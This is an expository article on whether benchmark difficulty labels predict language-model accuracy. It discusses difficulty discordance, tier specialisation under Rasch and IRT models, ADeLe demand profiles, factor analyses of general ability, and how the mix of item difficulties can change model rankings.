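| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little-known the given city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
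| Transforms | Reformat or edit a piece of text | Length of the text and amount of editing |

To put these on a common scale, Zhou and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely an average person was to fail. The researchers then chose the measures that best matched the replies and converted each one to a number from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 has 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word has 97. They tested each model on the tasks with 15 phrasings of the instructions and averaged the results.

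Accuracy fell noticeably with difficulty for every model. The correlation between difficulty and accuracy was high everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition, so people's expectations were a useful guide to where models would fail. But almost no model was fully reliable even on easy tasks. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level, after allowing for guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty.

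Zhou and colleagues call this mismatch "difficulty discordance", in which a model solves very hard tasks but fails some that people find very easy. For example, a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail when a user types "Add 3913 and 92". A user who has seen it get the long sums right has reason to trust it with the short one.

A model could limit the harm by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong, so the researchers counted refusals and other non-answers separately from wrong answers. Instruction-trained models gave fewer non-answers than raw models but more wrong answers, and non-answers generally didn't become much more common as tasks got harder. Human checking didn't make up for this, as people in a second study often accepted wrong answers as correct. These mistakes were rare enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are easy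 to check.

Some phrasings of the instructions also led to fewer errors on hard tasks but more on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger training sets contain more difficult examples and that developers' training has penalised hedging, but they didn't test either explanation.

The ratings may also make some tasks look easier than they are. They are based mostly on non-experts' expectations, and each difficulty level has the same number of items, so the lowest level is easy only relative to the others. In the locality task, even a question about cities near Toronto has a difficulty of 92, so errors at its lowest level are weaker evidence of discordance than errors on short sums.

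The models are also old, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. Newer models seem to have reliable areas in some subjects but not in others. In the DepthCharge study, five of the 20 runs had perfect scores on common-knowledge questions. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, five models of varying strength averaged 99.0% on the easiest mathematics problems, 92.3% on the easiest programming problems and 67.3% on the easiest chess puzzles. The best of them may do better than these averages. The study of nested sentences showed that reasoning at length doesn't always help on easy tasks.

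A perfect score on a tier doesn't prove that the model makes no errors at that level. If a model answers *n* questions without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the 90 common-knowledge questions in a DepthCharge run, that is 3.3%. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions answered without a mistake and an almost perfect answer key.

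### When reasoning steps don't predict difficulty

On some benchmarks, accuracy barely falls from the easier tiers to the harder ones. If this is because the tiers are too small, a gradient should appear with more items. If it is because the tiers mix topics, a gradient should appear among items on the same topic. If no gradient appears in either case, the difficulty labels probably measure something that doesn't limit the models' accuracy.

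The Indian financial regulation benchmark in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, called IndiaFinBench, is a clear case of a missing gradient. Its labels depend on the number of reasoning steps. Easy items need a single fact from a passage, medium ones combine several clauses or need a calculation, and hard ones span several regulations or need complex arithmetic. Only three of the 12 models declined at both steps, and the average over all 12 was flat:

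| | Easy (160 items) | Medium (182) | Hard (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

Sampling error could explain some individual results. Llama's rise of 11 points from easy to hard is about 2.3 standard errors, and it was the most striking result among 12 models. The flat average across models is harder to explain this way. If the models' average accuracy has a standard deviation of 30 points across items, the difference between the easy and hard tiers has a standard error of about four points. Sampling error could then easily hide a true decline of five points, but almost certainly not one of 15.

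The paper's explanation is that hard items often involve a long chain of amendments but the passage states each link explicitly, whereas medium items more often depend on one subtle qualifying phrase. A model that tracks long passages well could find the longer chain easier. This is plausible, and the case resembles NOLLI's kinship puzzles, where the hard tier had fewer steps than the easy one, but the explanation was made after the fact. A direct test would have people rate how subtle each item's wording is, without seeing the models' results, and then check whether those ratings predict accuracy better than the number of steps does.

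The mix of question types may also matter. The models averaged 91.5% on questions about whether two passages contradict each other and 67.2% on numerical questions. Contradiction questions compare passages from different regulations, which fits the definition of a hard item. If they make up a large part of the hard tier, their high scores could cancel out the effect of extra steps. A model could get 53 of the 62 contradiction questions right by always answering "no". The data are public, and comparing tiers within each question type would show how much the mix explains the flat accuracy across tiers.

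A third possibility is that the scores partly measure formatting. The main scoring program compares each answer with a reference text and can reject a correct answer because of its format. When a second language model judged the answers instead, it accepted 93 of the 99 DeepSeek-R1-Distill answers that the program had marked wrong on three of the four question types. The judge also makes mistakes, but if many of the recorded errors concern format, accuracy is a poor measure of how hard the reasoning was. The paper also attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline, the steepest of the 12, to the scoring method, so one of the three results that appear to support the labels is doubtful too.

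### Small tiers and guessing

Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *AraLingBench*, also report that accuracy does not fall steadily with difficulty, but they have much less data. Their benchmark has 150 multiple-choice questions on Arabic grammar, spelling, reading and other language skills. Three people rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and the majority rating set its level. Across 35 models, median accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium and 54% on hard. The most striking model was Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 58.0% on easy questions, 50.0% on medium and 73.1% on hard.

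The hard tier has only 26 questions, so Qwen's 73.1% is 19 right answers. Its accuracy is 23 points higher than on the medium tier, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, so the rise is a little over two standard errors. A difference that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or about once among 35 models.

The researchers suggest that hard questions may use words and constructions common in training text. That could be true, but the results are weak evidence for it. They also report that hard questions on morphology (how words are built) could be easier for models than medium ones, while accuracy on syntax fell steadily as difficulty rose. The 26 hard questions are spread over five skills, or about five per skill, so one unusual question can change the pattern.

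Two features of the benchmark would flatten a gradient even if the difficulty labels were good. Most questions have four options and the rest have three, so a model can guess some answers correctly. As a result, a 20-point fall in the share of questions it can answer without guessing lowers its score by only about 15 points. The researchers also screened the questions with native speakers before rating them, and kept only those the speakers found challenging. The easy tier therefore contains no very easy questions, which narrows the range of difficulty.

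AraLingBench's results are compatible with difficulty labels that don't predict model accuracy, but also with labels that predict it moderately well. IndiaFinBench is better evidence that labels can fail to predict accuracy, because it has more questions per tier and the models' average accuracy changes less from tier to tier.

### When more makes a task easier

Designers often try to make a task harder by adding to it, for example with more digits or steps. Whether this works depends on what the model has to do with the additions. In *PACESHOP*, Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can judge shopping assistants' answers. They took good answers and inserted one to four defects, such as recommending a brand that the shopper avoids. The model then has to decide whether each answer is good or bad.

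Qwen3 32B identified 74% of answers with one defect as bad, and 99% of those with four. A simple rule-based program rose from 88% to 97.5% over the same range. Lyu and colleagues expected this and treat a single defect as the hardest case. A designer who assumed that more defects made the task harder would have labelled the tiers in reverse order.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model has a 74% chance of noticing each defect, independently of the others:

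| Number of defects | Chance of noticing at least one | Chance of noticing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 93% | 55% |
| 3 | 98% | 41% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 30% |

Answers with more defects are easier to recognise as bad, because noticing one defect is enough. More defects would make the task harder if it required listing them all. Long sums are like the listing task, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

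Qwen's 99% on four defects is close to the 99.5% expected if it has an independent chance of noticing each one. The strongest models had flatter results across the four tiers, which could be entirely because they notice defects more often. A model that notices 95% of single defects can gain at most five points from additional ones, while a model that notices 74% can gain 26. This explanation is simpler than the one Lyu and colleagues propose, which is that smaller models rely on an accumulation of surface clues instead of understanding each defect.

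### Effort that costs people more than models

Some difficulty labels measure effort that matters to people but hardly limits models. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tried to extend its time-horizon measurements beyond software to other areas, including questions about videos. On video benchmarks such as Video-MME, a video's length may have had some effect on how difficult its questions were, but the link was too weak to calculate a time horizon. Models already answered well over half of the questions about hour-long videos correctly.

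Video length may not measure human effort well either. The answer to a question about an hour-long film may be in a single scene, and a person can skip through the film to find it. A better label might be the time people take to answer, or the number of scenes they need to combine.

Reading is a clearer example of work that takes people more effort than it takes models. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. A benchmark that graded such tasks by human reading time would put them in its hardest tier, although they may be easy for a model.

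Tasks that are quick for people can also be hard for models. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. Epoch AI reported that people succeeded on about 73% of them and the best AI systems at the time on a little over 40%. According to METR, OSWorld's makers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking in the right place takes a person almost no time, so a difficulty label based on human time would miss the main source of difficulty for those models. Such a label can also go out of date quickly, because better mouse control would make many of the tasks easier for models without changing how long they take people.

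## Do models specialise in different difficulty tiers?

Two models can both do worse as tasks get harder and still differ in which difficulty tiers they do well on. For example, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty. That could mean GPT-4 specialises in harder tasks, or only that it has more of the same ability as GPT-3.5 Turbo. To tell which, researchers need to know what scores a single ability would produce in each tier.

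### How a single ability can look like specialisation

Take again the two models with abilities of 0 and 1 in the Rasch model. Neither specialises, but the stronger one can look like a specialist in any of three groups of items, depending on how an analyst compares the scores:

| | Difficulty −2 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at ability 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Accuracy at ability 1 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
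| Stronger model's lead | 7 points | 23 points | 15 points |
| Its right answers, as a multiple of the weaker model's | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| The weaker model's wrong answers, as a multiple of its own | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Its odds of success, as a multiple of the weaker model's | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The stronger model looks best suited to medium items if we subtract the accuracies, to hard items if we take the ratio of accuracies, and to easy items if we take the ratio of error rates. Only the odds ratio is the same at every difficulty, because a gap of 1 in ability always adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(1), or about 2.7.

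Even log-odds can mislead if the analyst calculates them from a tier's average accuracy. Suppose half the items in a tier have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. The two models would score 50% and 61%, a lead of only 0.45 in log-odds. In a tier where every item has difficulty 0, the lead would be the full 1. The stronger model would then seem to specialise in the uniform tier, although the tiers differ only in how varied their items are.

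Guessing has a similar effect. On questions with four options, a guessing floor of 25% cuts the stronger model's lead from 1 to 0.47 at difficulty 2, but only to 0.98 at difficulty −2. An analyst who ignored guessing would conclude that the stronger model specialises in easy questions.

### Curves that cross

In any IRT model with a single ability and positive discrimination, the stronger model has the higher chance of success on every item, so it must be ahead in every tier. If one model is truly better on easy items and another on hard ones, a single ability cannot explain both results.

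A crossing is also the only pattern that doesn't depend on the scale. The same model is ahead in a tier whether scores are compared in percentage points, ratios or log-odds, but the tier where its lead is larger can change with the scale. Suppose model A scores 80% on easy items and 40% on hard ones, while model B scores 95% and 60%. B's lead is larger on the hard items in percentage points (20 against 15), but larger on the easy ones in log-odds (1.56 against 0.81). Log-odds are the natural choice if the Rasch model's logistic curve is right, but that curve is a convention, and other curves can fit the same answers about as well.

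A reversal in two models' ranking between tiers is good evidence of specialisation only if chance is an unlikely explanation for both leads. On IndiaFinBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points in the easy tier, and Llama beat Gemini by six points in the hard tier. Gemini's lead is more than three standard errors, but Llama's lead, 58 correct answers out of 64 against 54, is only about one. The ranking may really reverse, but chance could easily explain Llama's lead in the hard tier.

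Fitted curves need extra caution. METR's curves of success against human time are straight lines on the log-odds scale, and any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, perhaps at a length that none of the tasks have.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but a shorter 80% horizon, at 27 minutes against 32. That five-minute gap, which would suggest Opus was slightly worse at short tasks despite being better at long ones, is far smaller than the change a different fitted curve could make. METR warns that the fit is very sensitive to how models perform on very easy tasks, which tends to make the curve too flat. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

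### Testing for an interaction

Models can also specialise without crossing, if one is ahead everywhere but by more than its ability predicts in some tier. The test for this is whether there is an interaction between model and tier, meaning that the effect of a tier on the log-odds differs from model to model. The analyst adds a term to the regression for tiers:

log-odds of a right answer = tier's slope × model's ability − tier's difficulty − item's deviation + model's tier effect

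The last term measures specialisation. Each model's tier effects must add up to zero, because a model that does better in every tier simply has higher ability. Each tier has its own slope because discrimination may differ between tiers. If the hard tier has a slope of 1.5 and the easy tier a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1 in ability produces a lead of 1.5 on hard items and 0.5 on easy ones. Without the slopes, the analyst would mistake every strong model for a specialist in hard items.

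Adding terms always improves the fit to the answers used to estimate them, so the analyst should estimate the tier effects from half of the items in each tier and check whether they improve predictions for the other half. If a model did well on hard items only by luck, its tier effect will make those predictions worse.

On IndiaFinBench, Gemini is ahead of Llama by 1.16 log-odds in the easy tier and behind by 0.58 in the hard tier. This change of 1.74 is about 2.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time for two models chosen in advance. But this pair was singled out after the results were in, and the benchmark's 12 models make 66 pairs, so it would not be surprising for chance alone to produce one change this large.

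Detecting a difference between two models' declines across tiers takes about twice as many items as detecting a decline of the same size in one model, because it compares four scores instead of two. If accuracies are near 50% and answers are independent, each tier would need almost 800 items to give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, and few graded benchmarks are that large.

Building tiers from a panel's results can also create interactions between model and tier. For example, CARTE's panel models are probably at a disadvantage in its hard tier, so outside models of the same ability would look like specialists in hard questions.

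### ADeLe

A tier effect that passes these checks may still have little to do with difficulty, because hard items often require different skills from easy ones, such as specialised rather than common knowledge. To separate the effects of difficulty and skill, researchers need to know how much of each skill an item requires.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published a later version in 2026. Several of the researchers who found that models make errors on easy tasks also worked on ADeLe.

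They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 (none) to 5+, with three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, finding the relevant information and understanding what other people think. Five cover knowledge, such as natural science or everyday facts. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. A separate measure, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100%.

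- **Atypicality** is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in places such as textbooks or the internet. A model may simply remember the answer to a typical item.
- **Volume** reflects how long a fully competent person would need to read and complete the item. Ten simple additions that count as one item have more volume than a single addition, but they need no more mathematical ability.
- **Unguessability** is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. For a question with four options, it is 75%.

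The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. The rank correlation between this consensus and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the rubrics.

ADeLe's levels are meant to avoid the problem of arbitrary scales. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues note that stretching an IRT scale in any way that keeps its order gives an equally valid scale. They therefore define the levels by people's chance of success. At level 3, for example, a group of 1,000 people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets the item right, which means that about 3 in 1,000 people would get it right.

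The rubrics may not follow this definition closely. The preprint gives the Sally–Anne test as a possible example of level 4 for understanding other minds. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children can answer this by about the age of five, which means that far more than a few people in 10,000 can pass the test.

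### From ratings to ability profiles

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers select the items on which no other demand has a higher level than natural science. They then plot the model's accuracy at each level and fit a logistic curve, which they call a characteristic curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve passes through 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 items were selected and the model's ability was 4.3. Repeating this for all 18 kinds of demand gives the model's ability profile. Testing more models can't change this profile because it depends only on that model's results, whereas an IRT ability depends on the whole panel.

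The researchers made profiles for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and a family of small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. The profiles differed in shape as well as height:

- Knowledge mostly followed size. It was high in the very large models and lower in the small ones.
- Logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models trained to reason at length, including some with only 7 billion parameters. These models also did better at finding relevant information and at understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested the latter.

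Two models with different strengths can therefore reach similar overall scores. The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered 69.8% of all items correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is 29 times larger, answered 68.3%. The general pattern suggests that the Qwen model's stronger reasoning compensated for its weaker knowledge.

The same tier label can cover different demands. A "hard" tier of obscure facts, like DepthCharge's professional tier, favours large models, while one of long deductions favours models that reason at length. Either kind of model could look like a specialist in hard items on one benchmark and in easy items on another. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* version, likewise reports that newer models generally beat older ones, but not on every ability.

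The profiles are weaker evidence about specialisation by level within one kind of demand. Models that reason at length still had some success at the highest levels of finding relevant information, while other models generally levelled off at around level 4. But the gap between their accuracies would vary with level even if the models differed by a fixed amount in log-odds, so a gap that appears mainly at high levels could be the Rasch illusion again. Testing for specialisation directly would require checking for an interaction between model and level among items with the same other demands.

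### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings can predict which new items a model will solve. For each model, they trained a simple program on the 18 demand levels and the unguessability of items with known results. They scored its predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Random guesses would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1.

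The program scored 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones. A Llama model trained to predict success from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.69 on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore measure some aspect of difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar material. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the program's score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

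Microsoft says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure may be an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were right, since the preprint reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks.

Good predictions also aren't evidence that models specialise. Each program predicts only one model's results, and the ratings could predict those results just as well if all models found the same items hard. Using only six of the 19 ratings lowered the average AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone still gave fairly good predictions, so part of what makes benchmark items hard is unrelated to the skills they are supposed to test.

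### Limits of the profiles

The main weakness of ADeLe's profiles is at the top of the scale. There are few items at level 5 or above, and the best models still solved many of them. To fit a curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero accuracy at level 20 and give it half the total weight. The estimated ability of a model whose accuracy is still above 50% at level 5 therefore depends heavily on this assumption. A difference between abilities of 6 and 7 is much less certain than one between 3 and 4.

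The imaginary point also forces every curve to fall, so the curves can't be evidence that accuracy declines with demand. The accuracy at each level is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the fit.

Selecting items by their highest demand doesn't fully separate the abilities either. An item at level 4 for logical reasoning may also be at level 4 for mathematical knowledge, so it counts towards both. Several kinds of demand tend to rise together in existing benchmarks, which makes the profiles smoother than they would be with items that isolate one skill. Such items are rare, and the researchers recommend adding more.

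The preprint's models are also old, so it is an open question whether current models have equally uneven profiles. The same method could be used to test them, although the rubrics cover only text and the researchers suggest extending the scale above level 5 for stronger models.

### Can training create tier specialists?

Models trained mainly on examples of one difficulty might improve only at that difficulty. Ding and colleagues found signs of this when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on mathematics problems from narrow difficulty bands. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more widely in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*.

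They used six datasets, including grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions on many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). They estimated each item's difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to the results of more than 4,000 models per dataset, then divided each dataset into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. As a check, they tested Qwen3 models that had not been used in the estimates, and accuracy fell consistently from the easier bins to the harder ones.

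The researchers then took seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each bin. They tested each copy on the other nine bins and compared its accuracy with that of the original model. Gains were usually largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. With a large enough gap, training sometimes lowered accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the range upwards. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions.

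The pattern had exceptions. Training on any bin of ARC, a set of school science questions, made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved across a moderate range of difficulties, but the Llama models did not improve for most bins.

Gains in percentage points can mislead where a model already scores near 100%, so it is fairer to compare two trained copies of the same model in the same test bin. If the copy trained on easy items scores higher in the easy bins and the copy trained on hard items scores higher in the hard bins, a single ability can't explain the pattern. The results on MMLU-Pro and BBH suggest this pattern.

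But the copies may have specialised in kinds of task rather than levels of difficulty. BBH combines 23 kinds of task, and if some are harder than others, neighbouring bins will have a more similar mix of tasks than distant ones. A copy trained on one bin would then do best on nearby bins because it had practised those tasks. Faulty items may also have collected in the hardest bins, as they did among the questions that most models failed on CARTE, in which case training on those bins would teach a model mistakes. Repeating the experiment within one kind of task, with checked answers, would help to rule out both explanations.

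The results also conflict with earlier work. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hase and others, which found that training on easy items prepared models for hard test items almost as well as training on hard ones did. They suggest that the older studies used human measures of difficulty, which sort items poorly for models, and compared only two or three broad levels. In their own data, the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with model-derived difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A "hard" set based on reasoning steps in MATH would therefore contain many items that are easy for models, and training on it would be a poor test of whether skill transfers between difficulties.

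The new study trained each model copy on a single difficulty bin. Bins ranged from about 76 items in the smallest dataset to 1,200 in the largest. The study didn't test training on a mixture of difficulties, which is what developers normally do. Training on a single tier can therefore probably produce something like a tier specialist, but it is much less clear that ordinary training does.

### One general ability or several?

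The 18 abilities in an ADeLe profile may not be independent. If models that reason well also tend to know more, a single general ability could explain most of the differences between models. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden scores, called factors, that reproduce the correlations between models' results on different benchmarks.

There is extensive evidence that a general ability explains much of the variation in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation. No other factor was larger than expected from random data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounts for almost 70%, although up to three factors were larger than expected by chance.

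Even benchmarks that seem to test different things rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number and reports that this number predicts benchmark scores well, apart from some specialised models. Anyone who knows a model's general ability can therefore guess its score on a new benchmark fairly well without knowing what the benchmark tests.

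The best case for several abilities comes from assuming a general ability and examining the variation it doesn't explain. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and individual items from six benchmarks. They preferred a structure in which each item depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone.

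The leftover factors also varied differently with size and training. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor, on a scale where models typically differ by about 1. It also went with a rise of 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but with changes of at most 0.13 in the other five. ADeLe found a similar link between knowledge and size using different models and a different method, so this difference is probably real.

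Training to follow instructions was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the factor for IFEval, which tests that skill, and a fall of 1.03 in the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. The fall was much less consistent than the rise. Both results come from comparing existing models, which may also differ in other ways.

Benchmark-specific factors may not reflect skills. Hardy and colleagues also assigned items to benchmarks at random and found that the more flexible structures still fitted well. Some of the variation that the general factor doesn't explain must therefore come from sources other than skills, such as similar wording or the way answers are scored.

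Other evidence for several abilities is weaker or less relevant to difficulty. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component that distinguishes models that are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are, but it was barely larger than chance would produce. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for only 47% of the variation among 134 models on safety benchmarks, while three account for 77%. But some of those benchmarks measure how readily a model refuses requests, which depends more on developers' choices than on ability.

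*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the general factor weakened when models trained to reason at length arrived. On four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024. These samples are small, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. With four models, the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation even in random numbers, and usually for much more.

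### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which models each study includes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models that found three factors, and a later study that found a factor common to every benchmark. Zhou and colleagues think the studies most likely reached different conclusions because they sampled different models.

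A panel that covers many years makes the general factor look stronger, because old models are worse than new ones at almost everything. Epoch AI gives this as one reason for some of the high correlations between its benchmarks. Suppose a model's scores in mathematics and coding each equal its general ability plus a separate skill, and that each skill has a standard deviation of 1. If general ability has a standard deviation of 3, as it might in a panel with both old and new models, the two scores will correlate at 0.9. Among current leading models, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 1, and the correlation would then be 0.5. The separate skills vary by the same amount in both cases, but they matter much more when choosing between current models.

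When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of by leaderboard score, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place. Some of those changes are noise, since small errors easily reorder models with similar scores.

Most of this research compares benchmarks, so it doesn't directly test for specialisation by tier. Applying factor analysis to tiers would recreate the Rasch model's illusion in another form. Suppose 90% of models solve an easy item, 10% solve a hard one, and every model that solves the hard item also solves the easy one. This is a perfect Guttman pattern with a single ability, yet the ordinary correlation between the two items is only 0.11. Two equally difficult items that followed the same pattern would correlate at 1. A standard factor analysis could therefore put the easy and hard items on separate factors,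 which an analyst might interpret as separate abilities.

Hardy and colleagues avoid this by using tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely the abilities behind right-or-wrong answers are related. A factor analysis of tiers should do the same, and should use items of one kind, such as arithmetic problems, at several levels of difficulty, so that a change of subject can't produce an extra factor.

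## Can the mix of easy and hard tasks change which model wins?

If one model is better on easy items and another on hard ones, the share of each kind in the benchmark decides which model has the higher average:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average with a 70/20/10 mix | Average with a 20/30/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 20% | 80.5% | 47% |
| Model B | 85% | 65% | 35% | 76% | 54% |

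Model A leads by 4.5 points on a benchmark with 70% easy, 20% medium and 10% hard items, but model B leads by 7 points on one with 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard items. If 20% of the items are medium, A wins whenever more than 52% are easy.

The mix can reverse a ranking only if each model leads in at least one tier, and apparent cases of this are often noise. When one model leads in every tier, the mix changes only the size of its lead. For example, if easy, medium and hard items have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, then under the Rasch model, two models with abilities of 0 and 1 would be 11 points apart with the first mix and 16 with the second. Zhang and colleagues cite the risk of reversed rankings as one reason to weight items by difficulty, as RankLLM does.

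### A benchmark as a spread of difficulties

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out how far the mix can distort a comparison. They place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. If s(z) is a model's chance of solving an item of difficulty z, its expected score on n items is

score = (s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)) / n

Each of the n items adds a weight of 1/n at its point on the difficulty scale, and together these weights form the "empirical measure" in the title. Ten items of about the same difficulty therefore give that difficulty ten times the weight of a single item, whether or not the designer intended it.

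Users may care about a different distribution, such as the mix of easy and hard requests that a company's customers send. Sun and colleagues call this the target and measure how far a benchmark is from it by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. Turning the 70/20/10 mix into the 20/30/50 mix means moving 10% of the items from easy to medium and 40% from easy to hard. With easy, medium and hard at 0, 0.5 and 1, the distance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45.

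By their first theorem, one model's lead over another on the benchmark differs from its lead under the target by at most L times this distance, where L is the fastest rate at which the lead changes along the scale. B's lead goes from −10 points on easy items to 5 on medium ones, a change of 15 points over half the scale, so the rate is 30. Between medium and hard the rate is 20, so L is 30 and the limit is 30 × 0.45 = 13.5 points. The actual change is 11.5 points, from −4.5 to 7. With the same L, no benchmark at this distance could have put A ahead if B's lead under the target had been more than 13.5 points.

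The limit is hard to use in practice because L is unknown until someone has measured both models at every difficulty, and by then it is simpler to reweight the scores directly. The theorem also treats all items of the same difficulty as interchangeable, so it doesn't cover a target with different subjects.

### Improvements that fall into a gap

The study also proves that a benchmark can miss progress during training. Suppose a benchmark has no items between 0.4 and 0.6, and training improves a model only on tasks between 0.45 and 0.55. The expected score won't change, however many times the model is run. In general, if an improvement covers a range narrower than the largest gap between neighbouring items, then in the worst case no test can detect it more often than the test raises false alarms. A wider improvement must include at least one item, and enough runs will reveal it.

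The worst case is extreme because it requires the improvement to be confined to the gap. This can't happen under the Rasch model, which Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, because a rise in ability raises the chance of success on every item. A real improvement centred on a gap would probably also raise scores on items either side of it, though by less. Gaps therefore make progress harder to see but rarely hide it completely.

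### What 25 benchmarks look like

Sun and colleagues ran 12 open models, with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, on 21 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, logic, science, medicine and instruction-following. Each model attempted each item 4 to 32 times. For four benchmarks of agentic tasks, the researchers used existing results from 15 to 66 commercial models. They fitted the Rasch model, with a guessing floor for multiple-choice questions, and rescaled each benchmark so that its easiest item was at 0 and its hardest at 1. Because they had no particular use in mind, they took an even spread of difficulty as the target.

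Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from an even spread, which means that their items would have to move by an average of a tenth of the scale or more. Eight had a gap of at least a tenth of the scale. Only HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had both. The last column below is the average largest gap if the same number of items were scattered at random between the easiest and the hardest:

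| | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Largest gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
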